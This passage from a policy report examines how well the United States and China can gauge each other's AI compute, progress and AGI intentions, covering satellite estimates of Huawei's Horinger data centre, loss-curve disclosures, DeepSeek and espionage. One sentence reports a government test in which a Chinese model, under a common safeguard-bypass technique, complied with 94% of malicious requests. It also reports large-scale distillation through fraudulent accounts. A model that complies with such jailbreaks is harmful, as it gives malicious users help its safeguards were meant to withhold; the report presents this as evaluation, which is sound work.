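| Huawei 910C | 67,000 | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Nvidia H100 | 71,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Nvidia B200 or B300 | 50,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 4.9 × 10²⁶ |

The highest estimate is about six times the lowest, and only the lowest is under 10²⁶. Knowing who owns the site would narrow the range. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, so a site full of Huawei chips probably belongs towards the left of the table. The length of the run is also a guess, and doubling it would double every figure.

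Even an exact count of the chips would not prove that anyone had trained a model on them. The same chips can run trained models for customers, and according to Huawei's documentation, the servers at Horinger are designed for both purposes. The site gives off much the same heat either way. The two uses are also becoming more alike. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they would for a customer.

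Readings taken over time would be more useful than a single image. Customer demand tends to rise and fall with the time of day, whereas a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy around the clock and can make their power use jump or drop together. A sensor near the power lines might detect this pattern. But sudden jumps can damage equipment or destabilise the grid, so operators have good reason to smooth them out. They can use batteries or give idle chips pointless calculations, and both methods would also make a training run harder to recognise.

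### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of this kind for Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye first worked out which buildings were likely to hold AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones, so they need more cooling, and Cottier and Bye therefore excluded that zone. Four apparently complete buildings remained, and the type, size and number of their cooling units suggested that they could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

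The next step was to find out which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan is moving as the satellite takes the picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated record of the site, also mentions parked cars. By August 2026, three of the four buildings appeared to be in use. The fourth showed no signs of operation, but a local government announcement indicated that it was complete, and Epoch AI expected it to start up in December.

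The images could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips went into service four months after sale. Epoch AI also assumed that about 76% of the rack space was in use, a figure reported for the surrounding district. It concluded that the three buildings were using about 170 megawatts and held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these match about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

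The top of that interval is about four times the bottom, but the estimate is precise enough to show that Horinger is much smaller than SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power as the central estimate for Horinger, and even at the top of the interval Horinger would have only about an eighth as much as Colossus 2. The estimate is less useful for judging a particular training run. At the efficiency assumed for the H100s above, the whole campus could perform between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

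The estimate is weakest where it depends on the chips. If Huawei had filled the buildings with smuggled Nvidia chips, or left half the racks empty, the photographs might look much the same. Cottier and Bye checked their figure against Huawei's total sales and found that Horinger would account for about 11% of the 910C stock. The check would catch an impossible estimate, but it relies on the same sales figures. They also searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but a search that starts from public sources could miss a site the government had tried to hide.

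Imagery is better at giving early warning of new capacity. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. Another building, which should hold up to 100,000 newer chips, was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028. Other Chinese sites go up faster. Everlyn and colleagues report that developers routinely complete 100-megawatt facilities in under a year. A rival would still have months to notice the construction, but could not learn from it what the building was for.

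### Why computing power does not settle capability

Two laboratories with equal computing power can produce very different models if one uses it more efficiently. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore considers raw computing power a worse guide to capability than "effective compute", which also accounts for better algorithms.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much such improvements had contributed. They took a typical public model design and a public set of training data from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had the same effect as 12 times more computing power, and better designs the same effect as 3.7 times more. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to about 44 times more computing power. An observer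 who knew only the size of a laboratory's data centre would not see these gains.

These were tiny experiments, however. The largest used 10¹⁹ operations, and the run in the worked example used about 20 million times as many. Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible. They could test only public methods, not those that companies keep secret.

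Stealing a rival's method would not necessarily reveal its value. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes a small training run only 1.1 times more efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times more efficient. An intelligence service that tested the stolen design only in a small training run would badly underestimate it. Davidson suspects that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and wants them to publish the results.

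A laboratory with little computing power may also have a capable model because of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists distillation, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad as the three American sources on which Chinese companies have relied. He reports that the US government and the American laboratories moved to block all three in November 2026. The company whose model is being copied may be best placed to notice, because its records could show unusually large or systematic sets of questions from a few customers.

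Testing a released model shows only a minimum level of ability, because better prompts or tools might bring out more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that even this minimum is getting harder to measure. Tests also miss any stronger model the developer is holding back.

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access, which allowed a closer look at the company's internal progress. METR's report, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The confidence interval ran from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, so even an evaluator with inside access could not measure the rate precisely.

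The published version of METR's report left out some information and did not name the unreleased models, but readers tried to identify them. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an anonymous commenter noticed that two unnamed models on a chart had the same dates as public ones, and inferred that each shared its initial training with the public model of the same date. The commenter also guessed that another model belonged to Anthropic's Mythos series, based on its timing and score. These guesses may be wrong, but an intelligence service could make similar ones and check them against secret sources.

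### What OpenAI's disclosures revealed

OpenAI gave outsiders two unusually direct views of its internal progress in late 2026. The first came in October, when it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt.

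Rivals thus learned that OpenAI had a model that could do original mathematics at a high level, and that it made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. Such an ability would be hard to fake, because mathematicians can check a proof without trusting whoever supplied it. Rivals learned less from the manuscripts about how the company had trained the model, how much computing power each solution took or what else the model could do. A foreign government would have been particularly interested in its skill at weapons research or cyberattacks.

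The second disclosure was more technical. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well successive models could predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent. The measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is

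loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ),

where N is the number of pieces of text and p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to each piece before seeing it. A lower loss means better predictions. If the logarithms are natural ones, a fall of 0.15 means that the model typically gives the correct next piece about 16% more probability.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the results. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

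In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found from these figures that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times faster. At the new rate, OpenAI would need about five or six months to reduce the loss from 0.76 to the range where it expects further transformative abilities, compared with about three years at the old rate. A rival planning its own programme would badly want to know whether the new rate will last.

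The data do not show whether the acceleration will continue. It might if AI systems are increasingly helping to improve their successors. But an outside commenter in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and computing power within a few months. If so, much of the jump was catching up and would not recur. The commenter also used the chart's labels to guess which model had solved a famous mathematics problem.

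*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports a third possibility, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that it used only a small set of test data, though the post describes this as an unlikely explanation for the change.

Two broader indices of capability do not show the same break from trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative suggestion that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, which might explain the discrepancy. A government that saw only the loss figures could therefore be more alarmed than one that saw only the indices.

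Loss can also hide a company's progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Someone who had stolen only OpenAI's loss figures in 2025 would have missed most of what the company had achieved.

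Comparing companies is harder still. OpenAI measured its loss on its own private code, and models also divide text into pieces differently, which changes the score. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that laboratories rarely share such data. The two curves show how each company has progressed, but they are a poor guide to which one is ahead. Outsiders also have to trust both companies, since they cannot repeat the measurements without access to the models.

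### Why there may be no detectable threshold

A nuclear chain reaction either grows fast enough to cause an explosion or does not. An explosion shakes the ground and can spread radioactive debris, like that found in American and British air samples in 1949. The first AGI might come from another training run in a building that had been operating for a year, with no change in its power use or cooling. According to Rehman's Modern War Institute article, people would probably accept only gradually that superintelligence had arrived. Its effects might also appear slowly, because countries can take decades to absorb a new technology.

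The developer might not recognise the moment either. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that new abilities can surprise the people who build a model. In 2025 OpenAI's safety policy called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind used fourfold and sixfold increases. A model could gain an important ability between tests. Researchers could not reliably predict this from loss figures, because they do not know in advance which abilities will appear at which loss. OpenAI's prediction for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an informed guess based on earlier models.

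Outsiders might still see indirect signs. A company whose models had become very good at research might sell less computing power to customers and use more of it itself. It might also announce results in several fields faster than its staff could plausibly have produced them, as OpenAI did in mathematics. But a chip shortage might also lead a company to restrict its service, and an AI that excels at mathematics may be much weaker elsewhere. A state that wanted to hide AGI could keep its results secret and continue serving customers as before.

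Governments can respond by choosing their own thresholds, and CNAS recommends tracking key levels of performance as well as inputs. But a level such as "can do most of a laboratory's research" has to be measured inside the laboratory, and even then people may disagree about whether a model has reached it.

Anthropic's safety policy already contains such a threshold. It applies when capabilities progress twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a stock-market filing in late 2026, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report on the company that Anthropic had apparently crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. A foreign intelligence service trying to make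 the same judgement about a secret programme would probably have much less evidence.

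## How well the United States and China see each other's AI work

American analysts can inspect a Chinese AI model as soon as its developer publishes it, but they know much less about what the Chinese government wants from AGI. The strongest American models are closed, so outsiders, including Chinese analysts, can query them but not inspect them. But American companies announce their aims, testify about them to Congress and sometimes publish measurements of their progress.

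The table grades each side's knowledge using public evidence.

| Question | What the United States knows of China | What China knows of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Present capability | Good for released models, probably declining | Good for what released models can do, poor for unreleased ones |
| Rate of progress | Fair, with wide disagreement over the size of the American lead | Fair and improving, thanks to company disclosures |
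| Intention | Poor | Good for the companies, fair at best for the government |

Secret collection could raise any of these grades. The Chinese column is less certain because Congress and the American press expose at least some failures by U.S. intelligence agencies, while nobody does the same for China's Ministry of State Security. Outsiders can tell that Chinese spies have stolen American technology but not what Chinese leaders learned from it.

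### The DeepSeek surprise

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It performed about as well as o1, then OpenAI's best public model of this kind, and anyone could download it. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

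DeepSeek had hidden very little. One of its earlier models had set off a price war in China in May 2024, and it previewed R1 that November. In December it published V3, the base model for R1, with a technical report that put the final training run at about 2.8 million chip-hours, worth some $5.6 million. Some Americans had already changed their minds about how far behind China was. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, said in December 2024 that he used to think the United States was a couple of years ahead, but that China had caught up remarkably in six months.

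Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued soon after the release that V3 was roughly in line with existing trends. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on a somewhat better model nine to twelve months earlier. If that model cost $30 million and the gap was ten months, an equally good one would be expected to cost about $9.5 million. DeepSeek's $5.6 million for a slightly weaker model is fairly close to that. Amodei ran a competitor and wanted tighter controls on chip exports, so he had reasons to play the achievement down, but his arithmetic holds up fairly well. That a Chinese company would be among the first to reach the lower cost could not have been predicted from the trend.

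The public record does not show what American intelligence agencies had told the government, so it would be unfair to say they failed to warn about R1. Everyone else failed to read what was available. Well before R1, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, warned that the United States and its allies could not gather information on Chinese AI in enough detail to make rational decisions. The study was a one-time demonstration that Chinese progress could be tracked, and an institution was still being sought to pay for continuous tracking.

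Many people then overcorrected by taking $5.6 million as the whole cost of the model, although DeepSeek's report explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that the company's servers were worth about $1.6 billion. A government that believed the smaller figure might have decided that chips hardly mattered, and might have dropped its export controls or begun to suspect that China had many secret programmes.

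### What Washington asked its agencies to find out

Three months before R1, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. It made rivals' operations against the American AI industry a top intelligence priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024), and told agencies to pass timely warnings to developers. It also ordered a review of the president's intelligence priorities with these threats in mind, according to the legal website Lawfare. The published tasks were therefore mostly about who was stealing from American laboratories, and did not direct agencies to find out how far Chinese laboratories had got. The memorandum's classified annex may have gone further.

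The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published six months after R1, filled this gap on paper by directing the intelligence agencies and several other bodies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) highlighted this recommendation in their review of the plan. The plan also called for the government to test Chinese models, which became the responsibility of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

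CAISI's tests produced precise and useful findings. When it tried a common technique for getting around safeguards on a later version of R1, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But the government was slow to publish. Remler (2026) points out in *Red Lines* that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had released only three assessments of Chinese models, each of them weeks or months after the model came out and after the department had finished its technical work. Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department before joining CNAS, calls the result an "analytical vacuum" and wants assessments within 72 hours.

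The analysis existed before it was published, so the delay is better evidence of what officials told everyone else than of what they knew. Remler's other complaint matters more for an intelligence service. He thinks Washington pays too much attention to how far behind Chinese models are and too little to what they can already do, such as help with a cyberattack. Defenders of a power grid need to know what the models can do. A government worried about a shift in the balance of power also needs to know how large the gap is and how quickly it is closing, and experts disagree on this.

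The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the American lead at two to three months, down from 12–14. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) puts it at "at least several months" but acknowledges that such estimates are uncertain. Neither source is neutral. The Asia Society's analysis is sceptical that denying China chips can preserve a lead, while Anthropic is campaigning for stricter controls, which it thinks could extend the lead to one to two years. Both figures also depend heavily on the choice of tests and on comparisons of public models. The leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so their lead could be larger than public models suggest, unless Chinese companies are holding back just as much.

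Public intelligence assessments are vaguer still. In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, the American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That judgement is about ambition, and a country could be influential by selling cheap models everywhere without ever building AGI. That December, Congress passed a defence act requiring the Pentagon to create a committee on advanced AI, whose work includes assessing adversaries' pursuit of AGI. The act's intelligence provisions require the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft.

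### American sources in China

The agencies received these tasks after a bad decade for spying in China. According to a 2017 investigation by *The New York Times*, China killed at least a dozen of the CIA's sources and imprisoned others between late 2010 and the end of 2012, for a total of 18 to 20. Investigators disagreed about the cause. Some suspected a traitor, and a former CIA officer, Jerry Chun Shing Lee, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give secrets to China. Others blamed a covert communications system that Chinese counterintelligence had broken into.

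None of those agents could have reported on DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023. Their loss probably did lasting damage to recruitment, since an engineer at a Chinese laboratory who considers helping the CIA can look up what happened to them. The agency set up a China centre in 2021, and its director said in 2023 that it had made progress in rebuilding its networks. In 2025 it published videos in Mandarin inviting Chinese officials to get in touch. The number who did so is secret, and knowing it would do more than any other fact to change the grade for intentions.

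China has also made open sources harder to use. In 2023 its main academic database cut foreign subscribers' access to dissertations and conference proceedings, and foreign clients of a large Chinese financial data service lost access to some of its records. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American research based on such material had alarmed Chinese officials. A revised counter-espionage law, which took effect that July, widened the definition of spying to cover any documents or data related to national security. After its R1 model made DeepSeek famous, the press reported that the company's staff faced restrictions on foreign travel, which would leave fewer chances to meet them at conferences.

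The American agencies have meanwhile been shrinking. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* reported plans to reduce the CIA's staff by about 1,200 over several years, and in August the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced it would cut its workforce by more than 40%. Such cuts make it harder to build a new speciality quickly. The totals do not show whether the agencies lost people who understood Chinese AI, and a smaller CIA could even put more officers on China than before.

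In his CNAS report on AGI, Jacob Stokes judges that the American government and its intelligence services have not been organised to gather technological secrets for decades. Amy Zegart of Stanford University explained in Stanford HAI's *The Moment of Reckoning* (2021) that they reorganised around terrorism after the September 2001 attacks. She wanted a separate agency for open-source intelligence and easier hiring of people with the technical knowledge to understand other countries' technology. Stokes also wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project. He made this request in September 2026, which suggests that they had not finished that work and perhaps had not started it.

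However, the CIA has begun briefing leading American AI companies on China's AI work, using some top-secret material, according to a *Washington Post* report of 8 December quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026). This appears to break with a long-standing policy against giving foreign trade secrets to American companies for commercial gain. China "voiced concerns" the next day, according to The News International's *China breaks silence on report of CIA help for US AI firms* (2026).

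The CIA probably has some sources worth protecting, since it presumably would not make an exception to an old rule just to tell engineers what they could read in a published DeepSeek paper. The briefings could also improve the agency's understanding, because people who train large models can say which fragments of intelligence matter. But the companies' security is uneven, and each additional person who sees the intelligence raises the chance that China will learn what the CIA knows and how it knows it.

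### What China can learn about American laboratories

China can learn much of what it wants to know about American AI from published sources. American companies publish safety reports on new models, outside evaluators such as METR describe what they find in the laboratories, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released the pretraining loss curves discussed above. Chinese analysts also follow the policy debate. In March 2026 a centre at Fudan University published a discussion of a RAND report on American arguments over AGI strategy between a camp that demands speed and one that fears extinction.

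Chinese engineers can also query American models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, but customers there reach them through intermediaries and false accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and train their own models on the results, a practice called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes a joint warning about distillation that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued that September. Sixteen million exchanges are enough to test thoroughly what a model can do, but they reveal much less about how Anthropic trained it.

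China would need documents or people to learn about American training methods. The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account between 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. He pasted the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converted it into new files, and Google did not notice for about a year. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files described Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. They would help someone build a computing cluster but would reveal little about what Google's next model could do.

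Some people think that Chinese intelligence already has much more. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay from *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that spies hardly need to mount an operation, because researchers reveal important methods in conversation at San Francisco parties. Both works argue for far stricter security, and Ding's conviction proves only one man's theft, but their claim is still plausible. When Anthropic strengthened its defences in May 2025, it stated in its policy that they were not meant to stop state-sponsored programmes aimed specifically at the company.

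*Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American counterintelligence agencies had fallen behind China's efforts to steal technology. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) covers another hearing a month earlier, where some witnesses said that decades of theft had strengthened Beijing, while others warned against sweeping measures directed at China. A crackdown would also weaken American intelligence on Chinese AI if it drove away the Chinese-born researchers who know China's laboratories best.

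### Who has the easier task

China can surely learn about American plans and personalities in AI more easily than the United States can learn about Chinese ones, because the United States is an open society where companies promote their work and employees talk about it. A Chinese analyst can read sworn testimony by the head of an American laboratory and see former employees contradict it online.

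The claim is much weaker for the technology itself, because Chinese companies release their models' weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), while American companies guard theirs. American engineers can remove the safeguards from a released Chinese model and study its design without the developer knowing what they tried. Moonshot, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu all released new open-weight models within a few weeks around the lunar new year of 2026, as Remler notes. Zhipu's GLM-5 scored just behind the latest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic on popular coding tests.

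Chinese developers often explain their methods as well. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who testified to Congress in April 2026, linked to papers in which DeepSeek and Moonshot described new designs that let a model handle long texts with much less computing. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, adopted DeepSeek's design, and American agencies could read about it as soon as DeepSeek's competitors could. A Chinese intelligence service would have to break into OpenAI to learn the same about GPT-6.

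Chinese openness is incomplete, however, and may not last. By Anthropic's count, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published tests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. American engineers can run such tests on open weights themselves, but they cannot learn what the developers already knew. Companies that are catching up gain customers by opening their models, but they have more to lose from doing so once they reach the front. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are already starting to keep their best models closed. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes a debate in Washington over restricting Chinese open models. Such restrictions would give Chinese developers one less reason to publish them.

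If both trends continue, American knowledge of Chinese capability, which is now good, will get worse just as the gap narrows. An agency used to downloading its rival's best work may not notice immediately when that work is no longer public. The loss would resemble, on a smaller scale, what happened with Russian warheads after inspections ended, but without a treaty's lapse to date the change.

### Whether China is pursuing AGI

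In his CNAS report, Stokes describes four interpretations of China's approach, which he calls "lenses". He thinks China's mix of them is still developing and that AGI might never become Beijing's fixed goal. Other specialists disagree more widely, though they use much the same evidence, and their disagreements help explain why Stokes would not choose one lens.

Analysts disagree about what Chinese policy documents mean. According to Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology throughout the economy. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) likewise calls the idea of a two-country race misleading. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, citing local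 AGI programmes in Beijing and elsewhere from 2020 and AGI-linked targets in the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025. That plan also fits Chan's reading, since its main purpose is to put AI into factories, laboratories and public services.

Part of this dispute is about translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean artificial general intelligence in the Silicon Valley sense, but officials also use it for general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot. When China's Politburo called for attention to it in April 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, translators could reasonably choose either meaning. An American report that counts every use of the phrase as a commitment to AGI will overcount those commitments.

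Chinese company leaders are much more explicit about AGI than officials are, which leaves open whose statements represent China's aims. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng, in leaked remarks to investors in May 2026, made clear that he is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Moonshot also names AGI as its goal and that other companies discuss self-improving AI on earnings calls. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds the same ambition among start-ups and members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It also acknowledges an obvious reason for doubt, since Z.ai's chief executive spoke of self-improving AI just before the company sold shares to the public.

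Whether such statements are evidence of Beijing's intentions depends on the relationship between Chinese companies and the state. Remler argues that the party "collapses the boundaries" between state and private business, and that the law obliges companies to help its intelligence services. If he is right, the state can make use of Liang's ambition whenever it wants. But the government's ability to direct a company does not mean it has done so, and Remler also mentions practical difficulties in getting commercial technology to the armed forces. DeepSeek's aims are therefore good evidence of what China could decide to pursue, but only moderate evidence of what it has decided to pursue.

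China might also be pursuing AGI in a way that Americans do not recognise. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* documents official support for AI in robots and drones, both for commercial reasons and as a path to general intelligence. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, observes that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to come gradually through contact with the physical world, while Americans expect a sudden advance in software. Each view suits its country's existing resources: robot factories in China and abundant chips in the United States. Qian concludes that neither side is well placed to recognise what the other is building.

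The shortage of chips makes China's behaviour especially hard to interpret, because a China that badly wanted AGI but could not get enough chips would look much like one that did not want it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese companies' interest in efficiency, adoption and robotics to both the constraints on them and the government's priorities.

Export controls may slow China down, but they also remove one of the better ways to find out what it wants. Suppose an analyst starts with a 40% belief that Beijing is seeking AGI, and then learns that China has built no giant training cluster. Without the controls, the chance of China having no such cluster might be only 20% if it were seeking AGI and 98% if it were not, so her belief would fall to 12%. With the controls, the 20% might rise to 90% because the chips are not available, and her belief would fall only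 to 38%.

### How Chinese experts read American aims

American companies' aims are easy to read, and the government speaks bluntly in public. In the foreword to the Action Plan, whose title begins "Winning the Race", President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Matt Sheehan, a China specialist, told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it would all be over if the United States lost AI to China.

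People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) treats American alarm about China as a product of lobbying. It builds on a *Wired* report about a group that promoted fear of Chinese AI and was linked to a political fund with money from technology investors, including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. People's Daily Online is state media and has its own reasons to present the alarm as manufactured. But a Chinese official who believed the article might conclude that the American government did not mean what it said, which would be a dangerous mistake if the government did.

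An expert writing for China-US Focus, a website based in Hong Kong, makes the opposite mistake and sees successive US administrations as following a single plan for leadership in AGI. The article counts President Trump's 2019 order on AI as part of this plan, though the order was about research, standards and jobs and did not mention AGI. It also describes the Stargate data-centre project as the cornerstone of a January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, but Stargate is a private venture that OpenAI and its partners announced a week after President Biden signed the order. Some of this may be the translation problem again, this time from Chinese into English. Otherwise, the expert has treated two rival presidents and a group of companies as one actor with one purpose, much as some Americans do with China.

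The confusion is understandable, since the American position was not settled. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a Manhattan Project-style programme for AGI its first recommendation, but no such programme followed. A Chinese reader of the commission's report knew what some influential Americans wanted but still could not tell what the government would do.

Other Chinese experts look for common ground. In a collection from Tsinghua University by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Xiao Qian argues that cooperation on AI safety still matters, and Lu Chuanying compares the two countries' diverging paths to AGI. It is hard to know how much these scholars influence Chinese leaders or how freely they can disagree with them in print. Chinese reactions to American capability are easier to find and more alike. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could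 find and combine software flaws by itself, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had brought out a Gatling gun.

### Why intentions are harder to read

Robert Jervis, who developed the idea of the security dilemma, drew a distinction in 1970 between *signals* and *indices* that explains much of the difficulty. Signals are statements such as speeches and official plans, and an honest state and a deceptive one can say the same thing. Indices are facts so closely tied to a state's real abilities or aims that it would struggle to fake them. Capability has good indices, such as whether a model can prove a theorem, but most evidence about intentions consists of signals. The chip shortage has also made one of the few indices for AI unreliable.

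In later work Jervis showed that people tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe. Two Americans can look at the same Chinese robot factory and disagree about whether it is a path to AGI, depending on whether they already think Beijing is racing to build AGI. More evidence of this kind may only make both of them more confident.

*Knowing the Adversary* (2014), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, compares how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s with how the United States judged the Soviet Union's under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Intelligence agencies relied mostly on the rival's military capabilities, which they were good at measuring. Political leaders paid more attention to their own theories of the rival and to vivid impressions from personal meetings. The two groups could therefore disagree about the same country for years, as American agencies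 and politicians did over Soviet aims after Team B.

These are only three cases, and in all of them the agencies had tanks, aircraft or missiles to count. Analysts of AI have less to go on, but the same habits would probably lead American agencies to infer Chinese aims from chips and test scores. That would be a poor method because a large training cluster could serve a state seeking military dominance or a company seeking customers, and a government may not have decided how it will use a technology that does not yet exist.

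Well-placed agents might help with this, but they are the kind of source the CIA lost in China. Leaders can also talk directly, as Trump and Xi did in Beijing in May 2026, when they discussed AI and told their officials to set up further talks. Yarhi-Milo's cases include two very different precedents for relying on such meetings. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev partly through their summits, while US agencies still pointed to the size of the Soviet arsenal, and Reagan was largely right. Neville Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 wrongly believing that Hitler would keep his word.

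## How better collection can raise the danger in a crisis

In June 2019 Iran shot down a Global Hawk, an unarmed American surveillance drone, and claimed that it had entered Iranian airspace, which American officials disputed. The United States reportedly planned strikes on Iranian military sites in response, and President Trump called them off at the last minute. The drone was only collecting information, but its loss nearly led to an attack.

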